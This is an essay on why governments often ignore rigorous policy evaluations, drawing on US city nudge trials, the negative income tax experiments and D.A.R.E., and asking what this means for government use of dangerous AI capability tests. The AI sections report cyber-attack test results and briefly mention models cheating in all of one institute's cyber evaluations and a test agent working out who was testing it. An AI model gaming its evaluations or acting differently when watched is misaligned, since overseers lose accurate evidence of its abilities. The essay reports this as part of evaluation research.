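# Why rigorous evaluations often fail to change government decisions, and what this means for tests of dangerous AI capabilities

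## Policy trials and tests of dangerous AI capabilities

Governments pay for careful evaluations of their own policies, but officials often go on to make much the same decisions they would have made without them. This is easiest to see with randomised controlled trials, which assign a new policy to people or places at random, because a researcher can compare a trial's definite result with what officials later did. Since 2023, governments have also paid for capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or help make a biological weapon. It is not yet clear whether officials will use these tests more than they have used policy evaluations.

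*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) describes a US city department that ran a trial of text-message reminders for show-cause hearings, where people must explain why an authority should not act against them. The department stopped sending the reminders after the trial, though it now sends similarly worded texts about citations.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, completed a full takeover of a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The same job would take a human about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI advised organisations to install security updates and control access, but proposed no government action on the model itself.

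Neither case shows that anyone decided badly. The reminders may not have been worth the trouble, and governments do sometimes act against AI models, as they did in the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. But both cases show a gap between a measured result and a decision, and researchers know far more about that gap in city governments than in AI policy.

### How a policy trial works

The hearing reminders were one of 73 trials that US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a "nudge unit" that uses behavioural science to improve letters, emails and other routine messages. Another trial tested a letter about unpaid traffic fines. Before starting, the team and the city agreed to measure the share of people who made a payment within three months, checked that enough people would get the letter for a difference to show, and recorded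 their hypotheses and design.

People were then randomly assigned to a control group, which received the city's usual letter, or a treatment group, which received a simplified one. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should be alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, such as income and forgetfulness. If more people in the treatment group pay, the simplified letter is the likely cause.

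The result is a difference between two shares, and it comes with a standard error, which tells how far the estimate would typically stray if the same trial ran again with a new draw:

effect = p₁ − p₀

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of people who pay in the treatment and control groups, and n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of those groups. Across the 73 trials, an average of 15.1% of the control group did what the city wanted, and the new messages added 1.9 percentage points, a relative increase of 13%. The standard error of the average was 0.6 points, so average effects from about 0.7 to 3.1 points fit the data reasonably well.

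A single trial with the same two shares would need about 7,500 people in each group to be as precise. With 1,000 in each, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and a real effect of 1.9 points would be hard to tell from no effect.

A trial of this kind measures the average effect of one letter on one outcome, in one city at one time. It does not explain why the letter worked. It also does not show whether the letter would work in another city or five years later, which is the problem of external validity. No trial can settle the political question of whether the city should pursue these fines at all. Nor does a good result guarantee that the city will send the letter again. The cities adopted a tested message after only 27% of the trials.

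### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation starts from a scenario of harm that specifies who the attacker is, what they cannot do alone, and which missing piece a model might supply. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI calls this step risk modelling and argues that nobody can turn a test score into an estimate of risk without it. The scenario also shapes the test's prompts. If the attacker is a novice, the prompts should read like a novice's, and AISI suggests taking them from recordings of real novices.

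Testers cannot ask a model to cause a disaster, so they look for safe substitute tasks. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a 2025 talk on the work of the think tank RAND, Kevin Wei describes a range of tests that become more expensive as they become more realistic. The range starts with multiple-choice questions, followed by open questions, long tasks with many steps, and finally human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a job with the model's help. Most uplift studies are themselves randomised trials, in which one group uses the AI model and another uses, for example, an ordinary internet search.

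To test whether a model can carry out computer attacks, AISI uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must find a hidden string of text in a target system. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Such tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control.

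Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most that a model can do. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked badly. AISI's testers rewrite prompts, give the model tools, train it further on similar tasks, work around the protections that make it refuse, and let it run for longer. Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on each attempt at the network. It was still improving at that limit, so its score is closer to a lower bound on its ability than an upper bound. Testers can also overstate a model's ability if they tune their methods on the same tasks that they later score, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

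Scoring is simple when the task is to find a flag. For written answers, a second AI model usually does the marking, using a checklist written by human experts, and AISI compares its marks with the experts' own. Partial credit helps show how close a model is to full success. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Somebody must then decide what score is high enough to call for action. AISI says it aims to define, before testing, which results would put a model over a threshold that should trigger some action. It already writes down its methods, its points of comparison and the kinds of headline claim it expects before it gets access to a model, since a release may be only days or weeks away. But in its account of Mythos Preview, AISI compared the model with other models and with human working time, and named no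 score at which anybody should act. It concluded only that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network. AISI could not say the same of well-defended systems, because its simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The results of dangerous capability tests go to the developer, ideally before release, and to government. The public sees only part of them, because the details could help an attacker or let a developer prepare for the test.

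A capability evaluation differs from a safeguard test, which checks whether someone can get past the protections around a model. AISI wants those protections off for a capability evaluation, so it asks developers for a version that does not refuse requests. A model may therefore be very capable of harm and also well protected. A regulator who confuses the two results could restrict a well-protected model or approve one whose protections fail.

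Neither test measures harm after release. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes such "impact evaluations" from its definition of a capability evaluation because they measure what systems do in real settings. An example of an impact evaluation would be a count of actual break-ins in which criminals used a given model.

### Who runs the tests and who could act on them

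Developers test their own models, which they know best but also want to sell. RAND's evaluation teams take no money from the industry, which Wei says protects their standing with policymakers.

AISI has tested advanced models for the British government since November 2023, but it has no regulatory powers. techUK (2024), a trade association, noted that AISI intends its results as early warnings, not as rulings that a system is "safe" or "unsafe". AISI says the results give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene", which leaves the decision to ministers.

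The American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in 2025 out of the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main government contact for testing. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and works on evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Lutnick described the limits of its role by saying of AI, "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

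By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its published model tests carry the old name. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). In November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

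The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is in a different position because it enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Carro and colleagues note that the Act made the EU the first to require evaluations of such models. In the United States, the possible users of a test result include state governments with their own AI laws and the security agencies that work with CAISI. Developers everywhere also use test results, and are often the first to make a decision based on them.

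### How the two kinds of evidence differ

A policy trial usually measures a benefit, while a capability evaluation measures a hazard, so ignoring the results has different consequences. A city that ignores a trial in which a new letter worked better continues to collect roughly what it did before. A government that ignores a real danger may face a large and sudden loss, though acting on a false alarm burdens a company and its customers. The trial also directly measures the outcome the city cares about, such as payments. A model's score on attacking a simulated network is less direct evidence of harm, because a real attack also requires a willing attacker and a poorly defended target.

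The statistics work differently as well. Three successes in ten attempts is a very rough estimate of a success rate: the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 11% and 60%. For some purposes this hardly matters, because one genuine success is enough to show that the model can do the job. Ten failures would not show that it can't. "Genuine" needs checking, though, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The craft is also young. NIST has complained that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, and only on 24 November 2026 did it publish a first draft of its guidance on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

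Results from AI tests can also go out of date quickly. DellaVigna and colleagues could go back to the cities two to six years after a trial and ask about the same letter, but an AI model does not stay the same for that long. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second simulation, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower". A month later, a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" could be luck, but the "Cooling Tower" result made part of AISI's report from the previous month out of date. AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks, so an official may well be reading about a model that its developer has already replaced.

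To test a model, AISI needs a version without refusals, the ability to train it further, conversations with the developer's engineers and enough time to work. The developer of a closed model can refuse any of these. Anyone can download a model with open weights, so its developer has less control over testing. CAISI tested one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. Cities also controlled access to their own letters, but the office that granted access was the one that would use the results. It had little to lose from a bad result, whereas a developer about to release a product has a lot to lose.

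Finally, unlike a letter in a policy trial, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is plausible, since AISI reported in April 2026 that an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and part of its recent research activity.

### When lessons from trials would carry over

The city trials can inform AI policy only if results go unused because of how offices work, not because of something specific to letters. They are good evidence on this point because they removed most of the usual reasons for ignoring a result. The evidence was local and the change was cheap. The officials who would have to adopt a message had helped design it, and legal and political objections had come up before the trial began. City staff also remembered the results well, and 14 of the 15 recollections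 they offered years later were correct. Yet the strength of the result did little to predict whether a city kept the message. If ministries and regulators work the same way, more precise capability evaluations will not change many decisions by themselves.

The comparison between policy trials and capability evaluations is weaker where the evidence is weaker. An official who sets aside a capability evaluation may have a good reason, such as AISI's own caution about well-defended networks. Inaction after an AI test is therefore less evidence of inertia than inaction after a successful trial of a cheap letter. To blame the office for inaction, one would need cases in which the result was clear and the response was affordable. Fear might also move officials where a 1.9-point increase in fine payments does not, but we cannot learn whether it does from trials of reminder letters.

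AISI and CAISI also have less authority to act on their results than the city departments had. A department that liked its new letter could send it, but AISI cannot hold back a model, and CAISI depends on agreements that developers are free not to sign. Both must persuade another body, with other priorities, to act. In this respect, the cities' record is probably too optimistic a guide to how often AI tests will change decisions.

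Government purchasing may be the closest thing in AI policy to a letter that a city already sends. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluation when agencies procure AI. Officials already have to choose a model, and they can use test results in that choice. Stopping a release would require an office to start something new, and the cities seldom kept sending messages they had introduced for a trial.

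## What counts as using an evaluation

We need to define "use" before we can say whether governments use evaluations. The 27% adoption rate in the US cities does not measure how often a result changed a decision, because a city that kept a letter after a successful trial may have planned to keep it anyway. The rate also leaves out anything a city learned from a letter it dropped and applied to the next one.

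Much of the vocabulary comes from Carol Weiss, an American scholar who spent years studying how the US government used social research. Her 1979 paper, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, listed seven meanings of "use". Alkin and King write in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* that evaluators now mostly work with three broad kinds: instrumental, conceptual and symbolic. Evaluators later added "process use", the benefit people get from taking part in an evaluation, regardless of its findings.

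### Three kinds of use and how to prove them

An evaluation is used instrumentally when its result determines a decision. In *Climbing the Ladder*, Landry describes this as a study leading people to decisions "that would not have been made otherwise". Minutes that mention the study cannot prove this, because they don't show what would have been decided without it. Better evidence would be a record of what the office planned before it saw the result, or a comparison of many similar offices that received different results.

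Weiss thought this kind of use was rare because it requires many conditions. Somebody must face a well-defined decision and have the authority to make it, and the decision must depend at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, arrive while the decision is still open, and not offend any strong political interest. When studies did have a direct effect, she wrote, it was usually on "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions". How to word a letter about traffic fines is a decision of that sort, unlike whether to adopt a national income guarantee.

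Conceptual use means that research changes how officials think without settling any particular decision. Weiss wrote in 1977 that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems" (quoted in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*). Proving conceptual use requires evidence of what officials believed before and after the research, and some reason to attribute the change to the research rather than to the news or a change of government. Without that, the claim is too easy to make, because a disappointed researcher can always say that a study with no visible effect changed how officials think. Weiss also warned that false ideas can spread this way as easily as true ones.

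Symbolic use means citing a result to support a choice already made, or commissioning a study to deflect criticism. Dates matter most here, because an evaluation that a minister first saw in June did not produce a policy the minister announced in March. Weiss saw some value in such use, since a finding with committed supporters is more likely to affect the outcome.

Different people can use the same study in different ways, as happened with the most ambitious policy trials of the 1970s.

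### The negative income tax experiments

A negative income tax pays money to people with low incomes and withdraws it gradually as they earn more:

payment = G − tY

Here G is the guaranteed income, Y is what the family earns, and t is the rate at which the payment shrinks as earnings rise. One plan guaranteed a family of four $3,800 a year with a rate of 0.7. A family earning $2,000 would receive $2,400, and payments would stop at earnings of about $5,430.

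The US government ran four randomised experiments with such plans between 1968 and 1980, mainly to find out how much less people would work. Robinson Hollister, one of the economists involved, reports in Levine, Watts and colleagues (2024), *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments*, that families cut their total work by about 13%, from a base of 35 hours a week. This would have added about 25% to the cost of a national programme. The true figures may be higher. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments*, restored families that earlier analysts had left out and added new data from a similar Canadian experiment in Manitoba. They found that working hours fell by 21% to 36% for women and by no more than about 10% for men.

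Politicians first used the experiments before the results were ready. In August 1969 President Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan, which would have guaranteed every family $1,600 a year. Six months later the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency behind the first experiment, released early results from New Jersey and announced that there was no evidence that people worked less. Congress's auditors called the results premature, and officials later conceded that people did work somewhat less. This was symbolic use, because Nixon had already chosen his policy.

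The plan passed the House in 1970 but failed in the Senate, and it would probably have failed even if no experiment had been run. In *Social Experimentation in the Face of Formidable Fables*, Coyle and Wildavsky blame a clash of values, in which many liberals found the plan too stingy and many conservatives objected to paying people who did not work. They also cite a December 1968 Gallup poll in which 62% of Americans opposed a guaranteed income, while 79% favoured guaranteed work at the same income.

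The second episode is harder to classify. The largest experiment, in Seattle and Denver, randomly assigned couples to an income guarantee, subsidised job training, both, or neither. Its designers wanted to study the effects on work, but Groeneveld, Tuma and Hannan (1980) reported in *The Effects of Negative Income Tax Programs on Marital Dissolution* that payments also seemed to break up marriages. In their final figures, white couples on the five-year plan separated at 1.53 times the rate of the control group, and black couples at 1.57 times. Hispanic couples showed almost no difference.

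This was awkward for President Carter, whose 1977 welfare plan would have extended payments to poor two-parent families. His officials had argued that the plan would help keep such families together, because the existing system mostly supported single parents. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had talked Nixon into the earlier plan, held hearings on the research in November 1978 (Senate Finance Committee, *Welfare Research and Experimentation*, 1978). Around the same time, he told the Senate that the finding had made him question his support for a negative income tax.

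Hollister says that the finding contributed greatly to the failure of Carter's plan. Elmore, in *A Political Scientist's View of the Income Maintenance Experiments*, calls the direct effect of the experiments on policy "modest-to-negligible" and lists other reasons given for the failure: opposition from organised interests, competing priorities in the White House and a tight budget. Elmore has the better case. The 1977 plan never reached the floor of either house, and its other troubles would probably have been enough to defeat it. The administration also continued to pursue welfare reform after the finding, sending Congress two new bills in May 1979 (Carter, 1979, *Welfare Reform Legislation Message to the Congress on the Proposed Legislation*).

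The experiments had some instrumental use on a smaller scale. Robert Reischauer, replying to Elmore, recalled that officials and congressional allies discussed them at dozens of planning meetings, and that the findings influenced the design of Carter's plan in many ways. Moynihan may be another case, since he reversed his view and said which evidence had persuaded him. That isn't proof, because a politician may also cite a study when he wants to abandon a losing cause.

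The evidence for conceptual use is stronger. Before the experiment, supporters of a negative income tax expected it to stabilise marriages. Afterwards, *Do income maintenance programs break up marriages* (Cain and Wissoker, 1988) found that the conventional wisdom had become that it destabilised them, and that prominent critics of welfare were citing the experiment to oppose any expansion.

But the belief was probably false. When Cain and Wissoker separated the income payments from the job training and used all the years of data, couples who received only payments broke up 14% more often than the control group, a difference that chance could explain. Dropouts had also distorted the comparison. About 20% of control couples left the study, compared with 12% of those who were offered payments, and a wife who separated while on the payments had a financial reason to stay in the study. Correcting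 for this reduced the difference to about 5%.

A warning sign in the original results was that the largest effects came from the least generous plans, which offered a separated wife no more than ordinary welfare did. If money had been giving women the means to leave, the more generous plans should have had larger effects.

The original researchers published a rebuttal, and the argument went on for decades. Riddell and Riddell now trace the whole effect to Seattle, where random assignment seems to have failed. All the control families entered the study in December 1970, but half of the treated families entered between August and October 1971, after Boeing's near-collapse had pushed local unemployment to 14%. Treated couples in Seattle were 7 percentage points more likely to separate. In Denver the difference was 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and in Manitoba there was practically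 none.

So the finding that did the most to change minds was probably an error. Anyone counting how often governments use research would record this case as a success.

### The D.A.R.E. evaluations

The early history of D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education) shows how hard it can be to tell whether officials used an evaluation. Los Angeles police officers began teaching the programme in elementary schools in 1983, and it was immediately popular. Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001) reports that a 1986 study for the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, found "positive results", and that the department then gave D.A.R.E. $140,000 to expand nationwide. This order of events is consistent with the department awarding the grant because of the study, but also with it using the study as a convenient reason to fund a programme that was already popular.

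In 1994, a review funded by the Institute produced a less welcome result. The review, Ringwalt, Greene and colleagues (1994), *Past and Future Directions of the D.A.R.E. Program*, included a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. The published version, *A Meta-Analysis of Project DARE Outcome Evaluations*, covered the short-term effects of the core lessons and drew on both published and unpublished evaluations. According to the National Institute of Justice's summary of the review, *DARE Program*, pupils knew more about drugs and had better social skills after the lessons, but the effects on drug use were small and statistically significant only for tobacco. By then, 52% of American school districts had adopted the programme.

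A small effect on ten- and eleven-year-olds does not by itself show that D.A.R.E. failed, because few children of that age use drugs and the benefit might appear later. However, the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix's *Individuals* page classes a later test of the programme, from 2003, as very rigorous and as showing no evidence of an effect. *Just Say No to D.A.R.E.* (Rosenbaum, 2007) reviewed the research and recommended ending the programme or cutting it back sharply.

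Youth Today reports that D.A.R.E. lobbied against the 1994 review and that the Institute declined to endorse it. The programme kept growing for several years. The US attorney general was still praising the programme in July 2017, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2017). Most districts in the mid-1990s would probably have acted the same way if nobody had carried out the review.

Rosenbaum explains that from July 1998, school districts could receive federal drug-prevention funds only if they provided evidence that their drug programmes worked. A district that ignored the evaluations now risked losing that money. D.A.R.E. seemed to be in decline by the end of the decade, but bad publicity had been growing at the same time and may have contributed as much as the rule.

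Weiss thought there could be more to the case than stubbornness, and co-wrote a study of D.A.R.E. called *Good reasons for ignoring good evaluation* (Birkeland, Murphy-Graham and Weiss, 2005). One possible good reason is that districts wanted something other than less drug use. Felker-Kantor argues in *DARE to Say No* that the programme also taught respect for police authority. *Evaluating DARE* (Aniskiewicz and Wysong, 1990) found several meanings of "success" in Kokomo, Indiana, including the programme's value as symbolic politics. A district that mainly wanted children to get on with the local police could accept all the findings of the 1994 review and still keep the programme.

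That defence needs evidence too. The 1994 review found that the programme's effects on attitudes towards the police were also modest. And a district that took federal money to prevent drug use would struggle to justify treating the programme's effect on drug use as irrelevant.

### When ignoring a result is correct

Decision theory offers a way to separate good reasons from bad ones. The value of information is the expected payoff of choosing with a result minus the expected payoff of choosing without it. Even a rigorous result has no value to the person choosing if it could not change the choice.

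Suppose that a policy costs 100 and yields 300 if it works and nothing if it fails. Let p be the official's prior, meaning the probability, before any evaluation, that the policy works. Without an evaluation the official can adopt the policy, for an expected payoff of 300p − 100, or do nothing and get 0. Adopting is better whenever p is above 100/300, or one third. (A regulator deciding whether to act against an AI model needs a threshold of the same kind.)

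Now suppose that a perfect evaluation will reveal whether the policy works. The official will adopt it only if it does, and so gains 200 with probability p:

value of information = 200p − max(0, 300p − 100)

If p is above one third, this simplifies to 100(1 − p), which is the cost of the policy multiplied by the chance that the evaluation stops the official from adopting a policy that doesn't work. If p is below one third, the value is 200p, because the evaluation can then help only by leading the official to adopt a good policy they would otherwise have rejected.

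| Prior that the policy works | Payoff without evaluation | Payoff with perfect evaluation | Value of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.60 | 80 | 120 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 185 | 190 | 5 |

An official with a prior of 0.6 should pay up to 40 for the evaluation. With a prior of 0.95, the evaluation is worth only 5, so declining to commission one that costs 10 is sensible. Evaluations are worth most to people who are nearly indifferent between the options.

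Real evaluations make mistakes, which lowers their value further. Suppose one is right 80% of the time, whether or not the policy works. An official with a prior of 0.6 who sees a bad result should lower the probability that the policy works to about 0.27. That is below one third, so the official should drop the policy, and the evaluation is worth 8. An official with a prior of 0.95 who sees the same result should lower the probability only to about 0.83. This official should adopt the policy anyway, so the evaluation is worth nothing. To an outsider, the official would seem to be ignoring the evidence.

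Feeling sure is not always a good reason to disregard an evaluation. The 5 in the table is an average, because the perfect evaluation changes nothing 95 times in 100 and prevents a loss of 100 the other 5 times. An official who receives one of those five bad results and carries on anyway loses the full 100. Officials may therefore have good reason to act on an evaluation that was not worth commissioning. The prior also has to match the strength of the evidence that the program works. D.A.R.E.'s popularity with parents and police was a reason to expect that districts would keep it, but only weak evidence that it reduced drug use.

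Whether a finding should change a decision depends on the payoffs as much as the probabilities. Reischauer observed that sceptical voters and members of Congress would not distinguish between a 5% and a 20% fall in work, because any payment for working less offended them. Few votes depended on the size of the effect that the experimenters had spent years measuring. These opponents may have been wrong about welfare, but they did not misuse the evidence, since no plausible estimate would have changed what was best by their own standards.

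Non-use is a failure when an office carries on as before even though the result should have changed its choice, given its goals and the reliability of the result. It makes little difference whether nobody read the report or somebody read it and buried it. A district failed in this sense if it adopted D.A.R.E. to reduce drug use, kept it despite the drug results, had no other strong evidence that it worked and could have spent the time and money better. A district that wanted better relations with the police from the start might not have failed. If it came up with that aim only after the drug results came in, it was probably making excuses. Its records from when it adopted the programme would show what it wanted at the time.

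## How often tested policies are adopted

People tend to write about the cases that went wrong, so the story of D.A.R.E. doesn't show how often governments keep a policy that did well in a trial. Measuring that requires a complete list of trials and asking every office what happened afterward. DellaVigna and colleagues did this for the US cities. The Behavioural Insights Team gave them its complete records, and they dropped the trials that were hard to compare, such as those with cash rewards or no clear control group. That left 73 trials from 67 departments in 30 cities.

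### How the researchers measured adoption

Starting in March 2021, the researchers emailed and sometimes phoned each department, showed staff the messages from the trial, and asked whether the city still sent them. If it did, they asked for the current version. They also asked whether the city was already sending some form of the message before the trial. This took a year and about four exchanges per department, but they got an answer for every trial.

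A message counted as adopted if the department had used at least one of the new versions after the trial. This generous standard included a city that used the new version for a while but stopped during the pandemic, and a city that kept only half of the planned changes. Even so, only 20 messages, or 27%, were adopted. The rate would have been 78% if departments had adopted every message with a positive effect, and 45% if they had adopted only those with a statistically significant positive effect, meaning one too large to be easily explained by chance.

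### Which messages the cities kept

Before the results were public, 118 people, mostly academics or nudge-unit staff, forecast them. The table compares the cities' decisions with the average forecasts. Some of its figures come from DellaVigna and colleagues' summary of the work.

| Type of trial | Messages adopted | Experts' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 4 of 16 (25%) | 11% |
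| Positive but not significant | 6 of 24 (25%) | 23% |
| Positive and significant | 10 of 33 (30%) | 47% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% | 13% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% | 49% |
| Changed an existing message | 14 of 21 (67%) | 41% |
| Created a new message | 6 of 52 (12%) | 30% |

The experts' forecast of the overall adoption rate, 32%, was close, but they were wrong about what would drive it. They expected cities to respond strongly to the results, and expected it to matter only a little whether the message already existed. The gap in adoption rates between existing and new messages was 55 percentage points, five times what they forecast. Government workers did better than the academics, but still expected a gap of only 22 points. About a third of the forecasters had mentioned something like inertia when asked why cities might not adopt a message, but they didn't expect a larger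 gap than the others did.

The trials are good evidence that results mattered less than whether the message already existed, but they are weak evidence that results made no difference. The 5-point gap in adoption rates between trials with significant results and the rest has a standard error of about 10 points, so a true gap of 20 points or more would also fit the data. The 21-point gap between trials with the largest and smallest effects could be real or due to chance.

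Results seemed to matter when the city was going to send a letter anyway. In trials of existing messages, cities adopted 90% of those with significant results (which works out to 9 of 10) and 45% of the others (5 of 11). A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The same figures imply that cities adopted only 1 of the 23 new messages that had clearly worked, compared with 5 of the 29 that had not. Two of the new messages they did not adopt had raised the outcome by more than 20 points.

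In the 28 trial reports that explicitly recommended for or against adoption, the Behavioural Insights Team's advice mostly matched whether the results were statistically significant, so bad advice doesn't explain the low adoption rate. The cities had the results and a recommendation based on them, but usually sent no communication afterwards.

### The case for inertia

DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is organisational inertia, the tendency of an office to continue its existing routines. They separate the decision to send a message at all from the decision about what it should say. A city that already sends a yearly tax letter has made the first decision and has someone whose job includes sending it, so changing the wording is easy. A message created for a trial has no such routine, so it stops unless somebody decides to start it again.

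If this account is right, cities that did not adopt a new message should have dropped it without replacing it with other wording, and they did. This is weaker support than it seems, because in some of these trials the control group received no message. A city that disliked the new message for any reason would naturally go back to sending nothing.

Funding does not seem to explain the gap in adoption between new and existing messages. An existing letter already has a budget for printing and postage, while a new one may lose its funding when the trial ends. If this caused the gap, it should be smaller for emails and text messages, which cost almost nothing to send, but the researchers found nearly the same gap for electronic messages as for paper ones.

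This rules out postage as the obstacle, but not staff time, because somebody still has to pull the list of recipients, schedule the email and deal with the replies. The researchers' idea of inertia is broad enough to include a shortage of staff, which makes it hard to disprove. It also covers an office that forgets to send a useful message and one that decides the message isn't worth two days of somebody's time, though only the first has clearly failed to use its evidence.

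The researchers also asked officials what would help. They received answers about 25 of the 31 trials in which a city had not adopted a message despite promising results, and surveyed 45 officials from other US cities. Both groups rated priority from senior decision-makers as most useful, and stronger evidence and reminders as least useful. One official said that if managers do not expect evaluation work, "it falls off their priority list". These answers fit the inertia account, although officials may find it easier to blame their managers' priorities than to admit that they forgot.

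### Other explanations for the gap

Nobody randomly assigned cities to test existing or new messages, so the two groups of trials may differ in other ways. Trials of existing messages more often used physical letters and more often concerned revenue and debt (43%, compared with 17% of the trials of new messages). A city has an obvious reason to keep a letter that brings in money. However, the gap in adoption was still 60 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for policy area, effect size, city and several other factors.

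Some departments may be better run, and so both send more letters and adopt more improvements. The gap remained in comparisons within the same city, but only 10 cities had run both kinds of trial, and departments in the same city can differ a lot. The researchers also looked at how many forms each department put online and how often it updated them. On these measures, the departments were much like their counterparts in similar cities, but those with existing messages posted more forms than other departments did. So better-run departments could account for part of the gap, though probably not most of it.

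Officials might also have had firm opinions before the trials began. The researchers model an official who combines the trial result with a prior belief:

belief after the trial = w × result + (1 − w) × prior belief

w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₛ²)

Here σ₀ is how uncertain the official was before the trial, and σₛ is the standard error of the trial's result. The less certain the official and the more precise the trial, the more weight w the result receives. When the researchers fitted this model to the cities' decisions, w was only 0.13 for a typical trial. The fitted prior had a mean of 0.4 percentage points and a standard deviation of 0.23. Taken literally, this prior means officials were almost sure in advance that a new message would change the outcome by between 0 and 0.9 points. The estimates are very rough, but it is hard to believe officials were this certain when real effects ranged from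 below zero to above 20 points. The model also doesn't explain why they would have been more sceptical of new messages. If anything, a new message takes more effort to test, so they would probably have tested one only if they had high hopes for it.

In *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, Collins (2024) offers a more cynical explanation. Collins suspects that cities run trials with nudge units because it is "cool" and lets them say they are doing science, while adopting the results is less attractive. This would explain the gap about as well as inertia does. A city that only wanted to run a trial has no use for a new message afterwards, but it still has to send out tax letters. A similar gap would appear without this motive if some new messages were meant to be used once, for a particular recruitment drive or town hall meeting. Adjusting for broad policy areas would not fully remove this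 problem.

Some evidence suggests that cities did not care only about appearances. In 22% of the trials, staff reported that the city had used the ideas in other messages or run trials of its own, and such reports were more common after significant results. They were no more common when the trial had used an existing message, as one would expect if inertia affects only whether a city keeps using that particular message. But the researchers relied on what staff chose to mention, and staff who remembered a success may have been more likely to mention its influence.

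### Whether the messages were worth keeping

DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the messages the cities adopted improved outcomes by an average of 0.89 percentage points across all 73 trials. Adopting every message with a positive effect would have improved them by 2.70 points, so the cities got about a third of the possible benefit. For new messages, they got 0.32 of a possible 2.48 points.

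These figures probably overstate the loss. They use the best-performing version from each trial and treat every positive estimate as real, so they include some lucky results that would have shrunk if the city had continued. They also leave out the cost of staff time. Suppose a new reminder goes to 2,000 people a year and raises the response rate by 2.5 percentage points, so 50 more people respond. If each of them pays a $100 fine that the city would otherwise never have collected, the city gains $5,000, which justifies a few days of staff work. If they attend a town hall meeting instead, an official could reasonably decide to use those days for something else.

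Cities dropped 88% of the new messages, and some of those were probably not worth sending. But they also dropped nearly all of the messages that had clearly worked while keeping some that had not. That is harder to defend, because a department that weighed benefits against staff time should at least have favoured the more effective messages.

The sample also limits how far the result applies. After basic adjustments, the gap between existing and new messages has a standard error of 13 points, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 77 points. Even 27 points is a large gap, but only 21 trials involved existing messages. The cities had also volunteered to work with a nudge unit and had finished a trial. Another 27 trials in the team's records were abandoned because of logistical or bureaucratic obstacles. Governments less interested in evidence would probably adopt less. The trials tested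 small changes with few opponents, such as a letter about parking. Larger policies face political fights and budget limits, and inertia may be a minor problem by comparison.

### Adoption rates elsewhere

Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a fund set up within the US aid agency USAID in 2010, supported larger projects, with small grants for pilots and bigger ones for testing and expansion. Of the 41 innovations it funded between 2010 and 2012, nine (22%) reached more than a million people, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*. This rate measures something different from the cities' 27%. Many DIV projects spread through companies or charities, not governments, and a good programme for a small region might never reach a million people.

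Existing routines also seem to have helped development projects reach more people. Kremer and Thomas found in *Which Development Innovations Scale?* that projects were more likely to reach a million users if they used existing distribution networks, cost little per person and built on rigorous evaluations. Projects that use existing networks also tend to be cheaper, so it is hard to tell which of the two mattered.

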